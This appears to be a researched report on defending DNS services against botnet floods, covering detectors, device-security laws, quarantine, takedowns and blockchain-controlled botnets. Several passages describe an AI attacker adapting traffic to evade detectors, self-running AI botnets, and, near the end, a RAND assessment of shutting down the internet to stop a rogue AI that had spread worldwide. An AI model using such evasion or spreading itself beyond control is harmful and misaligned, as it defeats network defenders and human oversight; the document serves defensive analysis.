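Studies that use traffic from large networks are more informative. Xu, Ramanathan and colleagues tested their detector, Xatu, on data from a large internet provider. They found that it would cut the typical detection delay of the provider's commercial system by 9.5 minutes and help remove up to 44.1% more suspicious traffic. But they used the commercial system's alerts to identify the attacks, so the test can't measure how well Xatu finds attacks that the commercial system missed.

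*IXP Scrubber* (Wichtlhuber, Strehle et al., 2022) used traffic that networks had asked internet exchanges to drop. It tested a machine-learning model on data from five exchanges over up to two years, and examined how the model's performance varied over time and between locations. A DNS operator should ask for this kind of evidence before letting a detector block traffic automatically. Until then, it is safer to use machine learning as one filter among several, and only when the servers are overloaded.

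### What an attacker using AI could change

An AI could watch how defenders respond and change the attack in seconds. If the AI changes the traffic every P seconds and the defence needs R seconds to find a new filter, the service is unprotected for R/P of the time. If R is three seconds, the service is unprotected 1% of the time when the traffic changes every five minutes, and half the time when it changes every six seconds.

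Attackers don't need AI to vary their traffic rapidly, and doing so doesn't always work. Yoachimik and Pacheco report that the botnet behind the 29.7 Tbps attack randomised various packet features, but Cloudflare's automatic system still blocked the attack. Defenders can also keep earlier filters ready, so an attacker who returns to an old method gains little.

Zaro's results suggest that inventing new attacks would help an AI more than disguising known ones. His four detectors caught 90.9% to 99.7% of the known attacks he had altered to avoid detection, but only 22.8% to 76.2% of attacks of a kind they had not been trained on. One of his methods could read the detector's score after every change. A real attacker would have to infer the score from whether the service still answered, and because of anycast, a test from one place shows only whether one site is answering.

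An attack that moved suddenly from one country to another would be harder to counter. If an AI shifted it every two minutes, routing changes would always come too late, and each site would need enough capacity or filtering to handle the largest flood that could reach it.

An AI-run botnet that imitates genuine senders closely has to send far less traffic. Two million machines each sending one query a minute, like a small resolver, would send only about 33,000 queries per second, less than 2% of the example service's capacity. To reach 50 million queries per second, each machine would have to send 25 per second. That is 1,500 times the small resolver's rate, and a filter that tracks each sender's usual rate could detect the increase.

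## Shrinking botnets through device security, network filtering and takedowns

A filter protects one DNS service but leaves the hijacked machines available for the next attack. Reducing their number protects every possible target. Manufacturers can make devices harder to infect, internet providers can stop infected ones from sending floods, and police can seize the servers that control them. Police seized such servers on a large scale in March 2026, but Cloudflare counted six times as many attacks above 1 Tbps in the following quarter as in the previous one.

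### What the law asks of device makers

Mirai spread by trying factory-set passwords, and Dysphoria, a botnet that appeared in 2026, still gets into devices by guessing passwords and exploiting known flaws. Lawmakers have begun to make both methods harder, but the strictest rules don't apply yet.

| Place | Duties in force in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Since April 2024, consumer devices need a unique password or one the owner sets; makers must publish a contact for reporting flaws and say how long they will supply updates | No minimum period for updates |
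| European Union | Since August 2025, wireless products that connect to the internet must not harm networks; since 11 September 2026, makers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting | The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act start on 11 December 2027 |
| United States | Security standards for devices that federal agencies buy; state laws such as California's, which requires "reasonable" security features | No general federal duty for consumer devices; the federal security label is voluntary |

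The Cyber Resilience Act will go furthest, requiring makers to fix flaws for at least five years, or for as long as people normally use the product if that is shorter. Makers must already send authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, so authorities know which devices to watch.

These laws will take years to reduce K, the number of devices a botnet can infect. The Act's main duties won't apply to products already on the market unless their makers change them substantially. If households replace a sixth of their devices each year, half of the old ones will still be in use in December 2030. Amodei's dates for an AI takeover of the internet fall in 2027, before the main duties begin.

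Password rules would also have done little against the Kimwolf botnet, because many of its TV boxes came from the factory with proxy software or malware installed. Authorities would have to keep such boxes off the market, which is difficult when sellers abroad ship them directly to customers. They could start by buying the most popular models and checking what they connect to, as researchers have done. Owners can't count on an update to clean a box whose maker infected it, so unplugging it is safest.

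### Checking sender addresses

An internet provider knows which addresses it has assigned to each customer, so its equipment can discard any packet from a customer that carries a different sender address. Internet engineers have recommended this since 2000. This filtering is simple for a household with one connection, but a company that buys connections from two providers may legitimately send packets through one with addresses assigned by the other. A strict check would drop those packets, so the provider needs an up-to-date list of all the company's addresses.

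The provider pays for checking source addresses, while the benefit goes mostly to victims in other networks, which probably explains why some providers still don't do it. A few such networks can keep reflection attacks going. If one of them lets out 10 Gbps of forged requests and the replies are 50 times as large, the victim receives 500 Gbps. Because attackers can move to the networks that don't check addresses, getting 90% of networks to do so would not remove 90% of reflected traffic.

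Address checks let a victim trust the addresses in its logs and report them to the right providers, who can then find the infected customers. They don't stop floods like Aisuru's, which mostly used genuine addresses.

### Cleaning up infected homes

A provider can put an infected customer in quarantine, where the only pages that load explain the problem and how to fix it. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* with 220 customers who had Mirai infections. Among quarantined customers, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days. But 58% to 74% also disappeared in groups that received no warning, so quarantine accounts for only part of the 92%. Emails alone worked no better than doing nothing, perhaps because people ignored them.

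Mirai was unusually easy to remove, since restarting a device deleted it. If 74% of infections disappear in two weeks at a steady rate, the daily removal rate, d, is about 0.10. If 92% disappear, it is about 0.18. A botnet in which each machine recruits 0.15 others per day would grow at the lower removal rate and shrink at the higher one. Quarantine would have much less effect on a faster botnet. With two million vulnerable devices and a recruitment rate of 0.5 per day, raising d from 0.10 to 0.18 through quarantine everywhere would reduce the botnet's final size only from about 1.6 million machines to 1.3 million.

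Quarantine can cut off a household's phone or medical alarm, so the provider has to let those connections through. The provider also has to identify the right household, which is harder where many homes share one public IP address.

Cloudflare offers service providers a free feed of addresses that have taken part in attacks, and more than 800 networks have signed up. The company reports good cooperation but doesn't say how many infected machines the networks have cleaned or disconnected.

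### Filtering attacks on the way out

Internet providers themselves benefit from filtering outgoing floods, because such floods have overloaded their routers and cut off customers who weren't involved in the attack. Akamai (2026), which sells DDoS protection, lists degraded service at internet providers among the effects of the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets.

Suppose 100,000 infected homes on a provider's network each send 20 Mbps to the same target, for a total of 2 Tbps. If the provider limits each home to 0.5 Mbps towards that target, only 50 Gbps gets out, and the homes can still use the rest of the internet normally. The provider should apply the limit close to the customers, because a limit applied only where its network meets others would leave the routers in between exposed to the full 2 Tbps.

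A provider can also tell which household sent each query to its resolver, so it can slow down queries from infected households only. An authoritative DNS server can't see which household a query came from. The provider can also limit how many queries each home sends directly to authoritative servers, with exceptions for customers who run their own resolvers.

Unlike address checks, this helps roughly in proportion to how many networks take part, at least until attackers recruit more machines elsewhere. If networks containing a share c of a botnet's sending capacity block a share e of its traffic, the target receives

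1 − c × e

of what it would otherwise get. If networks with 60% of the capacity block 95%, the target still receives 43%, which would have been 13.5 Tbps of the record flood. That is still more than most DNS operators could absorb. Participation in a few countries would make a noticeable difference, though. In the first half of 2026, 14.9% of the attack requests that Cloudflare blocked came from Brazil and 13.4% from the United States.

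### Seizing the controls

The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) describes the action of 19 March against Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. American investigators seized internet domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure, while Canadian and German police targeted the people running the botnets. According to court documents, the botnets issued more than 200,000 (Aisuru), 90,000 (JackSkid), 25,000 (Kimwolf) and 1,000 (Mossad) attack commands. Kimwolf had far more machines than most botnets but issued only about an eighth as many commands as Aisuru.

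The aim was to stop the botnets from communicating and infecting more devices. The announcement doesn't mention repairing any of the three million devices, so most presumably stayed as vulnerable as before. Other criminals were already trying to infect them. On 2 January, Synthient had published the flaw that let Kimwolf spread rapidly. This slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that several other botnets then copied its method and competed for the same devices.

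In January, Google took action to remove domains belonging to IPIDEA, one of the largest of the residential proxy networks through which Kimwolf reached many homes (Reuters, *Google disrupts large residential proxy network*, 2026). *Google disrupts one of the world's largest residential proxy networks IPIDEA* (Cybersecurity Help, 2026) links IPIDEA to both Aisuru and Kimwolf. More than 550 hacking groups had used IPIDEA's addresses in a single week that month (Help Net Security, *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*, 2026).

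In July Google acted against NetNut, a proxy network of at least two million devices. Google (2026) believes this cut the number of devices available to the operator by millions, but explains why the reduction may not last. After the action against IPIDEA, proxy operators who had lost devices began buying capacity from competitors and reselling it, so their customers could continue using proxies. The devices behind the competing services remained exposed. Google's built-in Android protection also disabled apps that contained NetNut's software, but the company describes it as safeguarding certified devices, so it may not cover the many off-brand boxes that Kimwolf infected.

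Operation PowerOFF, a long-running police campaign, targets websites that rent out DDoS attacks. During an action week in April 2026 that involved 21 countries, police took down 53 domains, arrested four people and sent more than 75,000 warnings to customers, according to a Europol statement quoted in Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* (2026). The police had data on over three million accounts, so they warned the holders of at most 2.5% of them.

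The American part of the operation covered eight of these services, two of which claimed to launch tens of thousands of attacks a day. The U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* adds that investigators had seized over 100 domains used by such services in four years. They now also buy search advertisements warning people who look for attack services that these are illegal. The advertisements may deter a teenager angry about a video game, but they are unlikely to deter a determined attacker who wants to disable the DNS, and they would have no effect on an AI acting on its own.

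### Whether the takedowns worked

Cloudflare says the 69% fall in attacks above 1 Tbps in the third quarter "possibly" reflects the March action. The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026) changes this to "likely", a stronger claim than the figures justify.

The police acted 12 days before the first quarter ended, so almost all of that quarter's count of 130 comes from the time when the four botnets still had their command systems. The third quarter's count of 251 was down from an exceptional spring, but it was still nearly twice the first quarter's.

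That spring peak may have come from attacks reflected off corporate directory servers, which surged in the same quarter and collapsed in the next. If many of the largest attacks were reflected, seizing the controls of camera and TV-box botnets would have had little to do with either the rise or the fall. This is a guess, because Cloudflare doesn't break down its largest attacks by method, but it fits the timing better than a police action whose effect appeared three months late.

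March is also an imprecise starting point, because Akamai began working with others to disrupt the botnets in late 2025, and the actions against Kimwolf's spreading method and IPIDEA came in January. These earlier efforts may have kept the first quarter's count low, so the takedowns could have worked better than a comparison around March suggests. The second quarter might have been even worse without them.

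Counting only attacks above 1 Tbps also misses some of the effect. At the traffic rates per machine seen in the record flood, a botnet needs only 32,000 to 127,000 machines to exceed 1 Tbps. If police reduced a botnet from three million machines to 300,000, it could still launch as many attacks above that threshold, although its largest possible flood would be a tenth the size. An assessor should look at peak sizes and numbers of active machines as well as the number of attacks.

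Spamhaus (2026), which tracks online abuse, found 14,952 botnet command servers in the first half of 2026, 30% fewer than in the previous half-year. That figure covers botnets of every kind, including those that steal passwords, and fewer servers may not mean fewer infected machines. But the total number of network-layer attacks that Cloudflare blocked rose from 10 million in the first quarter to 13.2 million in the second and 18.2 million in the third. This rise is evidence against PowerOFF having had a lasting effect, because it targeted the services that launch most small attacks.

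Cloudflare's figures are one sign that PowerOFF may have worked. Attack traffic peaked at 165 petabytes in April, the month of the action, and the monthly average in the third quarter was 26% to 45% lower, depending on whether the April figure includes web requests. But some decline from the highest month was likely even if the police had done nothing.

Dysphoria shows that a takedown doesn't stop criminals from building another large botnet within months. XLab's *Botnet Rising Star* (2026) traces Dysphoria's development through variants of JackSkid, one of the four botnets targeted in March, and puts its size at over 200,000 machines. Shadowserver's *Dysphoria Botnet Special Report* (2026) listed about 296,000 compromised devices in August. If they all sent traffic at the rates seen in the record flood, they could reach between 2.4 and 9.2 Tbps. Dysphoria is still only about a tenth the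 size of the four earlier botnets combined, so it doesn't show that they have fully recovered.

The length of the relief depends on how fast a botnet recruits. If a takedown reduces it from N₀ machines to N₁, and it then grows at the rate b − d, it needs

t = ln(N₀ / N₁) / (b − d)

days to recover, ignoring the slowdown as it runs out of targets. The loss of its command servers reduced Kimwolf from about 1.5 million active machines to 200,000. At a growth rate of 0.3 per day it could recover in a week, and at 0.05 in 40 days. The same seizure therefore buys much more time if providers are cleaning up homes and makers are fixing the flaw.

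Taking over a botnet may work better than disconnecting it. Investigators took control of Rapper Bot, another large DDoS botnet, and charged its alleged administrator. Within weeks, the U.S. Justice Department announced that its private partners had reported no attacks from the botnet since, but it was too soon to tell whether someone else would capture the same devices.

Weekly counts of infected devices, starting well before a takedown, would test its effect much better than quarterly attack figures. The counts would have to include rival botnets that take over the freed devices. If police disconnected a million devices and rivals captured 700,000 of them, the number available to attackers would fall by only 300,000. Comparing the seized botnet with its rivals would overstate the takedown's effect, because the rivals would have grown partly by capturing its devices.

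### Botnets with no server to seize

Some operators now control their botnets through a blockchain, a public record that thousands of computers copy from each other, so seizing one computer doesn't delete an entry. Operators use the blockchain in two ways, which leave police with different options.

Dysphoria and a new version of Kimwolf find their command servers through blockchain names instead of ordinary domain names, which a registrar could suspend. Police can still seize a server, but the operator can enter a new address under the same name and the infected devices will find it. Dysphoria also relays commands through some victims' machines, which helps hide the server.

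Aeternum has no command server. Its operator writes commands to the Polygon blockchain, where infected machines read them. Qrator Labs' *Exploring Aeternum C2* calls this "effectively permanent" but relies partly on documentation from the seller, who has an incentive to make the product sound indestructible. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has since analysed three cases of malware linked to Aeternum and agrees that the method complicates takedowns.

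The machines still have to reach the blockchain, usually through public gateways that many legitimate programs also use. Unit 42 found five such gateways written into the new Kimwolf version. Gateway operators can refuse suspicious requests, and an internet provider can investigate when a TV box reads from a blockchain. If the gateways have ordinary domain names, the botnet also needs the DNS to reach them, so a successful attack on the DNS could cut off some of its own machines.

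Police can also arrest the operator. Only the holder of the digital key can issue new commands, so an investigator who obtains it might stop the botnet. Google said that its 2021 action against Glupteba, a botnet with a backup channel on the Bitcoin blockchain, reduced infections by 78%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Aeternum Botnet Shifts Command Control to Polygon Blockchain*. But Glupteba had ordinary servers that could be seized, which Aeternum lacks.

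If every infected machine ran its own AI model, there might be no operator to arrest and no key to capture. Defenders would then have to clean up infected machines faster and leave fewer devices open to infection. In the growth model, a botnet levels off at K × (1 − d/b) machines, where K is the number of vulnerable devices, b is the rate of spread and d is the rate of cleanup. The calculations so far treat K and b as independent, but a worm that tries devices at random finds victims more slowly when fewer devices are vulnerable, so halving K also halves b.

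| Change | K | b per day | d per day | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 million | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 million |
| Double the removal rate | 2 million | 0.5 | 0.4 | 400,000 |
| Patch half the devices | 1 million | 0.25 | 0.2 | 200,000 |
| Patch a quarter and remove machines 50% faster | 1.5 million | 0.375 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Patch 60% of the devices | 800,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Patch half, but the worm finds victims as fast as before | 1 million | 0.5 | 0.2 | 600,000 |

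Similarly, vaccination can end an epidemic before everybody is immune. Here, patching 60% of the devices is enough. The last row shows how AI could weaken this protection. If a model got better at identifying the devices still vulnerable, patching half the devices would only halve the botnet. The model might also find new flaws in patched devices, which would raise K again.

### Cutting off networks

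If a botnet kept growing despite these measures, someone would eventually propose disconnecting the networks it was using. Vermeer (2025) examines the extreme case in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, an American research institute. He assesses whether the United States could use any of three methods to shut down the whole internet at short notice, to stop an AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity.

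The companies that run the internet's main long-distance networks could stop announcing routes to each other, which would make most addresses unreachable. To force this, the US government would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and many are abroad. It might be able to isolate the United States by coercing the American ones, but the AI would keep running on both sides of the border.

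It could also shut down the DNS root. Vermeer considers this the more feasible option because nine of the 12 root operators have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in allied countries. He expects most lookups to fail after a day, but with a two-day TTL, about half of the cached root answers would still be valid by then. Resolvers with their own copy of the root zone could continue for longer. The AI could also store IP addresses so that it didn't need the DNS. Defenders would then have caused all the harm that people fear from an attack on the DNS, and might hardly have slowed the AI.

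The third way is to disconnect cables. A complete shutdown is impossible in practice because there are more than 1,500 internet exchange points and 600 active or planned submarine cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables could still disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links would keep working. A replicating model would copy itself more slowly, but it needs little bandwidth to send orders.

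None of these methods would remove the AI from any machine. People would have to do that afterwards, and organise the work without the internet. A shutdown that stopped a tenth of the world's output would cost about $30 billion a day and reach $200 billion within a week, around the low end of the damage that Amodei feared from the botnet. Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread globally, and he argues convincingly against acting alone and without preparation.

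The case for disconnection is stronger when the botnet is young and most networks are still clean. A worm that grows at 0.3 per day has 35% more machines after each day of delay, and closing the links to an infected network could keep the worm from reaching millions of devices elsewhere. But defenders have to know where it is. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that participants in a RAND exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents found they needed to know who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. A botnet that spreads quietly could be in every country before anyone proposes cutting a country's network links.

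Local measures, which Vermeer deliberately leaves out, are much more relevant to a flood against the DNS. For example, a provider might serve two million homes, 100,000 of which have infected devices.

| Measure | Who loses service | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Limit traffic to the target | Customers trying to reach the target | Reduces this flood; the machines stay infected |
| Quarantine infected homes | 100,000 households | Stops their floods and their attempts to spread |
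| Disconnect the provider from other networks | All two million households lose the outside internet | Stops its floods from leaving; the worm can still spread inside |

Disconnecting the whole provider would cut off 19 uninfected homes for every infected one, along with any hospitals and pharmacies that depend on it. This would make sense only if the provider couldn't or wouldn't filter, and the attack was likely to continue and was doing more harm elsewhere than the disconnection would do locally.

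Governments and providers therefore need to agree beforehand on who may order a network disconnected, which emergency connections stay open and when the order expires. They should also test whether the engineers can reconnect the network if their own phones, email and login systems depend on it.
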